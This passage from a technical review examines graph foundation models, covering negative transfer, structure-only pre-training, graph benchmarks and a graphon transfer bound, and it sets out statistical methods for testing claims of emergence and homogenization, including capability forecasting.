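Liu and colleagues also expect graph models to be versatile across tasks, which they call homogenization. GraphBFF did best on all ten of its tasks, but the tasks all came from one company's graph. A general model would have to work on graphs of molecules, road networks and bank transfers. The main danger is negative transfer, in which pre-training makes a model worse at a task than it would have been without pre-training.

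### Why graphs lack a common vocabulary

A language model can process both a chemistry paper and a personal letter because they use the same tokens, and a token keeps much of its meaning across texts. Graph datasets have no such shared vocabulary. One may describe each atom by its atomic number and charge, while another describes each person by age, biography and photograph. The third number in one description is unrelated to the third number in the other. The descriptions also differ in length, so a network built for one cannot take the other as input.

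Mao and colleagues argue in *Graph Foundation Models are Already Here* that graph models need a "graph vocabulary", a set of basic units that mean the same thing in every graph. Such a vocabulary can fail by treating different things as the same. Suppose that Ann knows Bo, Bo knows Cy, Cy knows Di, and nothing else is known about them. Ann and Di hold mirror-image positions, so an ordinary graph neural network gives them the same list of numbers. Predictions based on those lists then make Bo equally likely to know Ann or Di, although Bo knows Ann and is connected to Di only through Cy.

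A vocabulary can also fail because it can't represent anything new. ULTRA, a model that fills in missing facts in knowledge graphs, avoids both problems. Knowledge graphs store facts such as "Paris, capital of, France". ULTRA describes each node relative to the question, which would distinguish Ann from Di. It also describes each relation by how it connects with other relations, so it can handle relations that weren't in its training data. But this solution is for a single task, filling in missing facts.

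Even when two graphs share a pattern, linked nodes may be alike in one and different in the other. Friends often resemble each other, while most links on a dating site may join men to women. Mao and colleagues cite evidence that a single graph neural network can do well on one of these kinds of graph or the other, but not both. Node-level, edge-level and graph-level tasks also need different kinds of output.

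### Making tasks and features comparable

One remedy is to convert every task into the same type. For example, researchers can classify scientific papers by link prediction if they add a node for each subject and predict which one each paper should link to. They can also convert tasks about nodes or pairs of nodes into graph-level tasks by classifying the small graph around each node or pair.

How a task is formulated can determine whether pre-training helps. Mao and colleagues cite work in which pre-training on link prediction harmed node classification when researchers used it directly, and other work in which pre-training helped after researchers recast node classification as link prediction. They still consider it unknown whether one model can train on all tasks together without negative transfer.

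Researchers usually give the features of atoms, papers and products a common format by describing them in text. They write a sentence such as "an atom with six protons and four bonds", and a language model turns it into a list of numbers.

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Text-space Graph Foundation Models*, tested this approach on node classification in ten datasets, four of scientific papers and six of products. They compared several models with a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph neural network, trained from scratch on each dataset. The table gives average accuracy.

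| Model | Trained on each dataset separately | Trained jointly within each domain | Trained jointly across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.5% | – | – |
| OFA | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| LLaGA | 79.4% | 79.0% | 78.0% |
| GraphMAE | 77.8% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| DGI | 76.4% | 76.1% | 77.0% |

No jointly trained model matched the separate GCNs, but the best came within half a point, and some developers would accept that loss to maintain one model instead of ten. The averages also don't show that training OFA across domains lowered its score by 4.7 points on the papers but raised it by 0.8 points on the products.

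Chen and colleagues then removed the graph structure from OFA. Joint training still hurt performance on the papers, so the text descriptions were enough to cause negative transfer. Text gives features a common format, but the same words can indicate different labels in different datasets.

### Pre-training on structure alone

Davies and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Topology Only Pre-Training* by removing the features. They gave every node and edge the same value, 1, so a network could learn only from the pattern of connections. For a later task, they replaced the network's input layer with one that accepts that task's features.

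During contrastive pre-training, the network received altered copies of many graphs and learned to give copies of the same graph similar representations. A second network selected which edges to remove and learned to make this matching as hard as possible without destroying the graphs.

Davies and colleagues pre-trained on 250,000 molecules and 250,000 other graphs. The others were small pieces of a citation network, a fruit-fly larva's brain, links between Facebook pages, Pennsylvania's roads and social networks around Twitch streamers. Pre-training on all 500,000 graphs took about eight hours on one workstation.

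The baseline was the same network without pre-training. The researchers fine-tuned both versions ten times on each task, under the same conditions. All the main tasks were to predict a property of a whole graph, such as a molecule's solubility or the depth of a branching tree.

The paper says pre-training significantly improved 75% of tasks in the abstract, 76% in the introduction and 77% in the results. The results table marks significant improvements on 10 of 13 tasks, which is 77%. These tests were run without features. With features restored, pre-training significantly improved 6 of 7 molecular tasks, and the score on the seventh fell from 0.75 to 0.72.

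However, the baseline was weak. The table below gives scores for four of the molecular tasks, with features included. A score of 1 means the model ranks every positive case above every negative one, and random ranking gives 0.5.

| Network | Pre-training | ClinTox | BBBP | BACE | HIV | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Same network | All graphs, without features | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
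| Smaller network (GCC) | None | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Specialist (AD-GCL) | About 2 million molecules, with features | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On the HIV dataset, the baseline's ranking was worse than chance. The smaller network, which Davies and colleagues adapted from an earlier method, did about as well on average without pre-training as their own network did with it. Their comparison shows that pre-training helped their network, but a developer might have gained as much by choosing a different network.

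They conclude that their method broadly carries no risk of negative transfer. In their appendix, however, pre-training one of two alternative networks on all the graphs made average results worse on five of the seven molecular tasks. They had not tuned the settings for that network, but many users wouldn't tune them either.

### Why other graphs helped with molecules

The most surprising result came from comparing two versions of the model, one pre-trained only on molecules and one only on the non-molecular graphs. On the seven molecular tasks, each tested with and without features, the version pre-trained without molecules did better in 11 of 14 comparisons, did worse in two, and tied in one.

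Davies and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of local patterns in a more varied set of graphs. Removing the features may also have made molecules unusually uninformative. Without atom types, most molecules are just chains and rings, and a node's neighbours are almost never linked to each other, whereas in the Facebook and Twitch graphs they often are.

The result therefore doesn't show that social networks prepare a model for chemistry better than molecules do. The specialist in the table, which was trained on molecules with their features, had the highest average. Davies and colleagues also expect pre-training with features to work better where data are plentiful.

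They tested whether one dataset was responsible by leaving out each of the five non-molecular sources in turn. The resulting models still mostly did better than the one pre-trained on molecules. But particular datasets can matter a great deal. Without the Twitch networks, the score on ClinTox, a toxicity task, fell from 0.86 to 0.49.

### Meeting the definition without showing either property

Davies and colleagues say their models meet Liu and colleagues' definition, but call emergence and homogenization "less easy to demonstrate". The definition requires only that a model benefit from pre-training and be adaptable. Comparing the model with the same network without pre-training tests the benefit, and fine-tuning it on varied tasks tests the adaptability.

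Neither test compares models of different sizes, so neither can show emergence with scale. Each fine-tuned copy also learns its task from labelled examples, so its success does not show an unplanned ability.

The evidence of versatility is also incomplete. Davies and colleagues adapted the model to node and edge tasks, but on average across four datasets for each, pre-training raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on edge prediction and did not raise it on node classification. The model can be adapted to tasks at all three levels, as the definition requires, but pre-training clearly helps only on graph-level tasks.

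### Eight models on 33 datasets

*Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that tests eight models on 33 datasets. It separates a graph's topic, such as finance or proteins, from its format, such as whether it changes over time or has several types of node. Earlier benchmarks mostly varied only the topic, so they couldn't show whether a model would work on a new format.

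The benchmark has four settings:

| Graphs used in pre-training | Graphs used in testing | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Many topics and formats | New datasets | The best models usually beat networks trained from scratch, but no model led throughout |
| Many topics and formats | The same datasets, now with some labels | Pre-training on the target graph alone sometimes did better |
| Citation networks only | Mostly other topics | A broader mixture usually helped, but not for every topic |
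| One simple format | Other formats | A broader mixture helped with some formats and hurt with others |

In the main tests, each model received one labelled example per class. The researchers repeated each test 250 times with different examples and random seeds. They compared the models with a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. These two networks learned only from the labelled examples and the target graph.

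The gains on new datasets were uneven. On PubMed, a network of medical papers, the best model, GFT, scored 53.6% and the GCN 48.6%, but several of the eight scored below 42%. On T-Finance, a financial network, G2P2 scored 63.0%, the GAT 53.9% and the GCN 42.2%. On ogbn-mag, a large academic network, the best model scored 5.9%, the GCN 5.8% and the worst model 0.3%. Someone who picked one of the eight without testing it could easily do worse than with no pre-training.

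Results also varied greatly between runs. The GCN's accuracy on T-Finance had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, far more than the gap between most models' averages. With so few labels, accuracy can depend more on which examples are labeled than on the model.

When the test datasets had been part of pre-training, the benchmark could include GraphPrompt, which pre-trains only on the target graph. Yu and colleagues report that GraphPrompt beat all eight general models on Cora (a citation network), Elliptic (a network of Bitcoin transactions) and the HIV molecules.

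The HIV result is weak. GraphPrompt beat the general models only on macro-F1, a score that counts each class equally, with 36.2 against 35.3 for the best of them. GCOPE, a general model, was more accurate, at 54.2% against GraphPrompt's 50.5%. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so neither model had learned much from one example per class.

General pre-training did better on FB15K-237, a knowledge graph, where G2P2 got 17.3% right and GraphPrompt got 5.5%. But on ACM, an academic network with several types of node, HeCo, a method designed for such graphs, reached about 81% after pre-training on that graph alone, far above any of the eight general models. The drawback of HeCo and GraphPrompt is that they must be pre-trained on every new graph, which a general model is supposed to make unnecessary.

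### Whether variety helps

For five of the seven topics, the broad mixture did better than citation networks alone in at least half of the comparisons. The mixture also contained many more datasets, so some of the benefit may come from quantity.

Molecules were again an exception. On two molecular datasets, the models pre-trained only on citation networks were more accurate than those pre-trained on the broad mixture in 9 of 14 comparisons, although the mixture included molecules. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This resembles Davies and colleagues' result, but most of these models kept the features, so removing features cannot be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues conclude that similarity of topic predicts transfer poorly, because datasets on one topic can differ in their features, labels and structure.

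Mixing formats improved performance on knowledge graphs, graphs with text, and graphs whose linked nodes tend to differ. It often hurt performance on graphs that change over time or have several types of node. Models with text encoders generally did worse on graphs with text if they had not been pre-trained on any such graphs.

### Whether graph foundation models already exist

Mao and colleagues say that no graph foundation model can transfer across all tasks and domains, although the title of their paper implies that one exists. They sort existing models into three families. Task-specific models such as ULTRA do one task in many domains. Domain-specific models such as DiG, which covers chemistry, do many tasks in one domain. Primitive models such as OFA handle a limited number of tasks and domains.

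Gutteridge, Bronstein and Dong (2026) write in *Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize Over Architecture?* that effective models for any domain "remain elusive". In *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) describes the evidence that graph foundation models differ fundamentally from task-specific networks as "suggestive rather than settled".

Much of this disagreement is about how broad a foundation model must be. The Stanford definition requires a model to serve a wide range of tasks, but not every domain. BERT qualifies although it handles only text, so a chemistry model that serves many chemical tasks can reasonably be called a foundation model too. The case for ULTRA is weaker because it works across domains but does only one task.

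A more substantial question is whether a general model is possible, which Mao and colleagues leave open. They raise the possibility that training on unrelated graphs brings no benefit, but also suggest that graphs may share patterns nobody has found. Davies and colleagues incorrectly present them as assuming there is no benefit. The gains from structure-only pre-training support the idea of shared patterns, at least for graph-level tasks.

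### A theory of when transfer fails

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* how far two domains can differ before a fixed model's outputs change. They treat each domain as a graphon, a function W(u, v) that gives the strength of the link between nodes at positions u and v between 0 and 1. To generate a graph with n nodes, one draws n random positions and reads off the link strengths.

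For two graphs from different domains, they prove that an ordinary graph neural network's outputs differ by at most

gap ≤ L (1 + C) (ε₁ + ε_domain + ε₂)

L measures how much the network can magnify a change in its input, and C is the sensitivity of the positional encodings, which are numbers that represent each node's position in the graph. ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far each graph departs from its graphon by chance, and ε_domain measures how far apart the two graphons are once their positions are relabelled to make them match as closely as possible.

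The chance terms shrink roughly as 1/√n, so making a graph four times as large roughly halves them. But larger graphs do not shrink the domain term, because it reflects a real difference between domains. If every link has strength 0.5 in one domain and 0.6 in the other, ε_domain is 0.1 however large the graphs are.

C can make any of these differences matter more. A common positional encoding uses the graph's eigenvectors with the k lowest eigenvalues, which are patterns of values across its nodes. When two eigenvalues are close together, a tiny change to the graph can swap or mix their eigenvectors. For this encoding, C grows as √k divided by the smallest gap between eigenvalues, so adding eigenvectors for more detail can make the encoding less stable.

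In experiments with eight artificial domains, accuracy held up on familiar domains, but errors rose sharply on graphs from altered ones. A smaller measured difference between training and test data did not always mean fewer errors. With the training data fixed at 100,000 nodes, shifting it towards larger graphs steadily reduced the difference, but test error fell at first and then rose because the network was trained on too few small graphs.

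Zhu and colleagues also added larger artificial graphs to three real datasets, with mixed results. On COLLAB, adding 1% extra graphs reduced the error rate from 43.8% to 40.7%, but adding 5% raised it to 47.5%.

The theorem limits how much outputs change, but not how many answers are wrong. Outputs should change when the right answers differ between domains. Two datasets can also have the same graph but conflicting labels, like the pair in which one is labeled with each paper's subject and the other with its year. The domain term is then zero, yet what a model learns from one dataset may lead to wrong answers on the other. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that labels depend only on a graph's structure.

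It also assumes dense graphs, in which each node links to a sizeable share of the others. Most large social networks are sparse, since a person with 500 friends in a network of a billion members is linked to almost none of the others. Zhu and colleagues expect the error to decompose similarly for sparse graphs, but with different rates, and they leave graphs with features or several node types to future work.

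### Benchmarks that suit shallow networks

Tests on many datasets are weaker evidence of versatility if one simple design can handle them all. Gutteridge and colleagues make this criticism of two models for node classification, GraphAny and TS-GNN. Given some labelled nodes, both can label the others in a new graph without further training, and both did well on a varied set of benchmarks. But in the published tests, neither used information from nodes more than two steps away.

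GraphAny combines several simple predictors of the form

Ŷ = S X W

where X holds the nodes' features and S determines how information moves along the edges. The weights W come directly from the labelled nodes by least squares. GraphAny's five versions of S use a node's own features and those up to two steps away, so no choice of W can bring in anything more distant.

To test this limit, Gutteridge and colleagues gave each node in an artificial graph a random number. They labeled each node by whether the numbers at nodes about k steps away summed to more or less than zero. GraphAny's accuracy was close to chance whenever k was above 1. Adding longer-range versions of S improved results at some distances but lowered the average score across 25 standard benchmarks by 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points.

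They conclude that no single architecture suits every task. Their experiment supports this for GraphAny's mixture of simple predictors, which they trained on one citation network. A more flexible network trained on many graphs might learn to ignore distant nodes when they don't help.

Their own model, GOBLIN, tries different versions of S on the new graph's labelled nodes and keeps four. It got more than 90% right at every distance from one to eight steps in the artificial task. On the 25 benchmarks it averaged 68.0%, compared with 66.2% for TS-GNN and 65.8% for GraphAny. But its lead over TS-GNN came from four datasets, and on the other 21 it was about half a point behind on average. The largest gain was 21 points on Wisconsin, where GOBLIN relied mostly on nearby nodes, so longer range doesn't explain that gain.

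City road networks are a better test, because classifying a junction by how accessible it is can require information from up to 16 steps away. GOBLIN averaged 23.5% across four cities, compared with 18.5% for GraphAny and 17.4% for TS-GNN. Two-layer networks trained separately on each city reached 21.1%, though Gutteridge and colleagues acknowledge that deeper ones do much better.

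## What evidence would show either property

Gutteridge and colleagues showed a weakness in earlier tests of versatility by building a task that short-range models could not do. Claims of emergence and homogenization need the same kind of test, in which researchers first specify the claim and then run an experiment that could refute it.

### A test for emergence, step by step

1. State the ability, the sense of emergence and the result that would count against the claim. "The model learns from examples" is too vague to fail. "Models above some size can label an unseen graph from four examples per class, and smaller ones cannot" is specific enough.
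2. Train a ladder of models, meaning several sizes with the same design, training method and data. If the larger models also train on more data, a new ability may come from the data. The claim then covers computation as a whole, not the number of parameters.
3. Train each size with several random seeds, because a single run per size can put a threshold in the wrong place.
4. Score the same outputs with a discrete measure, such as exact accuracy, and a continuous one, such as the probability of the right answer. Otherwise the scoring rule might account for a jump.
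5. Exclude test items that were in the training data. Larger models memorise more, so leaked answers can look like an ability that appears with scale. The safest course is to write the questions after fixing the training data.
6. Forecast the large models' results from the small ones, and publish the forecast before testing the large ones. It should include a range, so that it can clearly miss.

Not every sense of emergence needs every step, and coarse-grained emergence needs one more.

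| Step | Unplanned | With scale | Abrupt or unpredictable | Coarse-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check what the developers trained for | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ladder of sizes | No | Yes | Yes, closely spaced, or frequent checkpoints for a jump during training | No |
| Several seeds | Only to show that it is typical | Yes | Yes | Only to show that it is typical |
| Discrete and continuous measures | No | Helps to detect weak abilities | Yes | No |
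| Exclude test items seen in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published forecast | No | No | Yes, if the claim is unpredictability | No |
| Change internal variables and observe the effect | No | No | No | Yes |

The choice of continuous measure also matters. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, whereas the logarithm of one over the error rate has no upper limit. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy gains less than one percentage point but makes a tenth as many errors. They estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation. An accuracy curve that flattens near 100% may therefore hide steady progress, just as a flat curve near zero can.

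### When a score of zero hides an ability

Suppose that a small model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time. On a test of 200 questions, the chance that it gets none right is

0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82

so it will usually score zero, and a researcher may report that small models lack the ability. All that a zero on 200 questions supports, with 95% confidence, is that the true rate is below about 1.5%. The table shows the chance of a zero for other rates and numbers of attempts.

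| True success rate | 200 attempts | 2,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 14% | Almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 82% | Almost 0 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 98% | 37% |

Having a 95% chance of seeing even one success at a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

Adding questions does not help if the test scores only each model's most likely answer. A model might give the right answer a probability of 10% on every question and some wrong answer 30%. It would score zero however long the test was, although about one in ten randomly sampled answers would be right.

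A rare success can also be luck. The most common sum of two three-digit numbers is 1,099, which is correct for one pair in 900, so a program that always printed 1,099 would score 0.11%. Researchers need to compare a success rate of 0.1% with guesses of this kind before treating it as evidence of a weak ability to add.

Guessing makes a weak ability much harder to detect on multiple-choice tests. A researcher needs about 15,000 questions to have a good chance of distinguishing a model that is right 26% of the time from one that guesses among four options and is right 25% of the time.

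### Sampling until a model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, deal with the resolution problem by sampling many answers to each question. Their method, PassUntil, keeps drawing random answers until the model has succeeded r times. If the last of these successes comes on attempt K, the estimated success rate is

P = r / K

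They usually set r to 1 or 2 and stop after at most 100,000 attempts. Easy questions finish quickly, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones.

The probability that a model gives a correct answer can be hard to read directly from the model, because many tasks have several acceptable answers and even a single answer can be written in several ways. For example, GPT-4's vocabulary allows "123" to be one, two or three tokens, and the total probability is spread over all the ways of splitting it.

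When r is 1, the estimate is too high on average because a lucky early success produces a very high value. For a question with a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%. Stopping at the second success and using 1/(K − 1) removes the bias. PassUntil also does not work on multiple-choice questions, because a model can soon succeed by guessing. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues removed films with common words as titles from a test in which models name the film described by a row of emoji.

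Repeated sampling should not replace the ordinary score. If a model succeeds in C of N attempts, an unbiased estimate of its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

With 3 successes in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 27%, which makes a 3% ability look substantial. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, this number describes the current model. It does not predict or limit what the model could do after more training.

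*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that once a model had made enough attempts, further attempts rarely solved new problems. A score of zero after that many attempts is much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than a zero on an ordinary benchmark.

### How well forecasts do

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They assumed that a model with N parameters succeeds with probability

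P(N) = exp(−c N^−α)

where c and α are positive constants. This follows from a power law for the loss, much like the formula behind the argument that scoring rules create jumps. They fitted it to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of the largest one, either with one curve for the whole test or with a separate curve for each question.

| Task and training data | Actual success rate | One curve for the test | One curve per question |
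|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs, trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing programs, trained on the mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates, trained on the mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Films from emoji, trained on the mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best forecast was off by 0.05% of the actual value, but the same method overestimated the emoji result by 19%. The forecasts were also short-range, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Still, a model with a success rate of 0.261% would score zero on most 200-question tests, so the method successfully forecast abilities that an ordinary test would probably miss.

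Other abilities grew faster than the formula allows, with growth speeding up as the models got larger. This happened on five of eight tasks that required learning an unusual pattern from examples. Hu and colleagues prove that if a task required a chain of reasoning steps, each obeying the formula, growth would slow down instead, because the hardest step would eventually limit the whole chain. They suggest that a model contains two mechanisms for the task and that the faster-growing one takes over. A curve based on this idea fitted better, but it has twice as many adjustable constants, and they fitted it after seeing the results. On the other three tasks, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

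Fine-tuning is another way to look for an ability before it appears. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. With ordinary prompts, the checkpoints with 3 billion parameters scored at or near chance on four benchmarks. After fine-tuning on one of the tasks, the better checkpoints rose above chance, and more fine-tuning data moved this take-off point to weaker checkpoints. Snell and colleagues describe the loss at take-off as

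E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in a prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which larger models began to improve sharply. That is a fairly wide margin, since in a later experiment with Meta's LLaMA 2, the same researchers equated a 0.15 drop in loss with going from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters.

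Snell and colleagues also measured how far ahead their method works by leaving the best checkpoints out of the forecast. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much computation as the best model in the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on mathematical word problems, 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on common-sense questions. They contrast these ratios with the thousandfold range OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which applied to abilities that smaller models already had.

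These were all forecasts of known results. Snell and colleagues made only one forecast of an unknown result, for APPS, a hard programming test on which no LLaMA 2 model scored above 0.2%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model they could test had 70 billion, so the forecast remains unchecked. They also don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that is already there or speeds up its development. If it reveals one, the claim that smaller models lack the ability means only that they don't show it when prompted.

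Patel and colleagues found a way to predict models' reasoning scores better than loss on general text does. They measured how well each of 18 models predicted expert solutions to the test problems, token by token, and called the resulting scores proxy metrics. A weighted combination of 80 proxy metrics ranked the models on unfamiliar tests with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss.

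They also used proxy metrics from the first 80,000 steps of one model's training, about an eighteenth of the total, to forecast its accuracy at the end. Across ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation. The proxy forecast was the most accurate on five of the ten. Because the test covered a single training run, it doesn't show that the method would work from small models to large ones.

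All ten benchmarks were multiple-choice, a format on which performance is particularly hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the probabilities that models give the incorrect options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it gives the other three options 0.2 each, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.6. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting how probability will shift among the incorrect options on each question.

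Researchers tested five model families. For about 90% of the questions in a science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation. That share fell to 40% when they divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The Brier score did no better than the divided probability, although it is continuous. A team that has to use multiple-choice questions should therefore publish a forecast for the probability of the right answer as well as for accuracy.

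One of the five families was a slight outlier, and the researchers suspected that benchmark questions had leaked into its training data. Such a leak could also ruin a forecast by raising the small models' scores for reasons unrelated to size.

### Separating size from method

An ability that appears in a ladder's larger models can be attributed to scale because nothing else changes between the models. Successive commercial models usually differ in many ways at once. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a trained model for good answers. An ability that o3 has and GPT-4o lacks is therefore not evidence of emergence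 with scale.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed the speedup to reasoning models. Pre-training loss does not reflect such gains. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes this loss as useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

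Even a change in pre-training loss can have several causes. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

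Scaling laws make it possible to check roughly whether size alone could explain this. If loss L falls as a power of computation, with exponent α, then

yearly fall in L = α × g × L

where g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of computation. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast from a similar level, g must be 7.1 times as large. If computation had been quadrupling every year, it would now have to grow by a factor of about 19,000 a year. Steady growth in size therefore cannot explain the change, but a large, delayed increase might explain part of it.

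gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an explanation of that kind. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, gw argues, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, along with several increases in size. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks that more efficient use of computation accounts for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The published losses cannot separate these causes. They also come from one kind of text, so a change in the share of code in the training data might lower them without any general improvement.

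Comparing companies gives a little more information. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on a capability index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anyone who attributes both changes to size would have to explain why they happened at different times. Nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reasoning training. This guess is reasonable, but two companies are a very small sample, and they differ in other ways.

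OpenLLaMA allows a much more convincing comparison because its two versions differ only in their training text. Snell and colleagues compared the versions by their loss on the same separate collection of text. On MMLU and the common-sense test, the second version's scores started to rise sharply at a higher loss than the first's, so the difference in training text explains the shift.

To separate size from method, a developer could train a small and a large model with the old method and another pair with the new one. Suppose that the results are:

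| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 5% | 20% |
| New method | 15% | 60% |

The larger size adds 15 points with the old method and 45 with the new one. The new method adds 10 points to the small model and 40 to the large one. The total gain of 55 points can't be split into fixed shares for size and method, because each makes the other more effective. Outsiders could not see this if a company published only the 5% and the 60%.

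### Tests for homogenization

Task versatility can be tested with one model. Researchers choose the tasks before pre-training, include node, edge and graph tasks from several domains, and keep at least one whole domain out of the training data. They adapt one checkpoint to every task using the same procedure. For comparison, they train a good small specialist and the same network without pre-training, and spend equal effort on tuning each.

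The results should include the number of tasks on which pre-training helped and the largest loss. If pre-training adds 2 points on each of nine tasks and lowers the score by 15 on the tenth, the average still rises by 0.3 points, which hides a serious case of negative transfer. Counting the improvements isn't enough either, because about half the tasks would improve by chance if pre-training made no difference. With 20 tasks, at least 15 must improve for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

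Measuring consolidation requires a defined population of applications, such as every diagnostic tool in a country's hospitals. Researchers can draw a random sample from a list of these applications, find out which base model each one uses, and repeat the count a year later. With a sample of 400, the margin of error for any base model's share is at most about 5 percentage points. The main difficulty is getting a complete list and honest answers about what each product is built on.

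When a high share of applications use the same base model, researchers still have to measure joint failures to show that the applications fail the same people. Hard cases cause joint failures even among unrelated systems, so the best baseline is a set of systems that judge the same cases with the same accuracy but do not share a base model.

An experiment can provide that baseline by varying only the base. Suppose a team pre-trains five base models and adapts each to five applications, making 25 systems. For any two applications, the team can compare pairs of systems that share a base with pairs that don't. The cases and adaptation data are identical, so any consistent difference in joint failures comes from the base.

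For example, suppose every application fails on 10% of cases, and two applications fail together on 5% of cases if they share a base and 3% if they don't. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 1%. An analyst who had seen only applications with a shared base might attribute all 4 percentage points above that 1% to the base, when it accounts for only the 2 points between 3% and 5%.

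If the five base models differ only in their seeds, the experiment measures the effect of sharing one trained copy. If each also has its own training data, the experiment captures the effect of sharing data as well. Patel and colleagues used DataDecide, a collection of small language models of various sizes trained on 25 different bodies of text, to predict which text would produce the best larger model. Researchers could use the same models to test whether training on separate data makes errors less alike.

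### An imagined family of graph models

Suppose a university group wants to show both properties in a new family of graph models. It pre-trains models of five sizes between 1 million and 100 million parameters, with five seeds for each size, and all 25 learn to predict hidden edges in the same public graphs. The group makes the larger models wider rather than deeper because extra layers can harm graph networks for reasons unrelated to model size.

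The claimed ability is to label the nodes of an unseen graph from four examples per class, without further training. The group turns this task into link prediction by adding a node for each class and linking the examples to it. The ability would be unplanned only in a weak sense, because the models were trained to predict links, but it could still be emergence with scale.

With four classes, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time, so PassUntil would not help. The group needs about 15,000 test nodes to detect accuracy one percentage point above guessing, and more if the nodes come from only a few graphs, because neighbouring nodes are not independent. It also needs to remove papers or molecules that appear in both the training and test collections. It records the probability of the right class as well as accuracy, and publishes its forecast for the largest models after testing the other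 four sizes.

The main scientific risk is a shortage of data. If the loss on unseen edges stops falling before the largest size, an ability may be missing only because the public graphs were too small.

The pre-training is feasible. If each run took eight hours on one workstation, as it did for Davies and colleagues, 25 runs would take just over eight days. If each run needed as much computation as GraphBFF's, which took at most 12 hours on 64 processors, eight processors could finish all 25 in 100 days. The 100-day figure is probably a large overestimate, since GraphBFF's model was 14 times the size of the largest one here.

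The group could test versatility with one of the five largest models. It could also use all five as the bases in the joint-failure experiment, which would then require 25 adaptations but no new pre-training. To find out whether separate data matters, the group would have to pre-train more models on separate collections of graphs. This would probably still be feasible at one of the smaller sizes.

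The group could not train a series of increasingly large models up to billions of parameters, mainly because it would need a graph like Meta's. It also could not fully test consolidation. It could count the public projects that build on each graph model, but it could not see which models banks or hospitals use privately, and its own models would have no users until other people adopted them.
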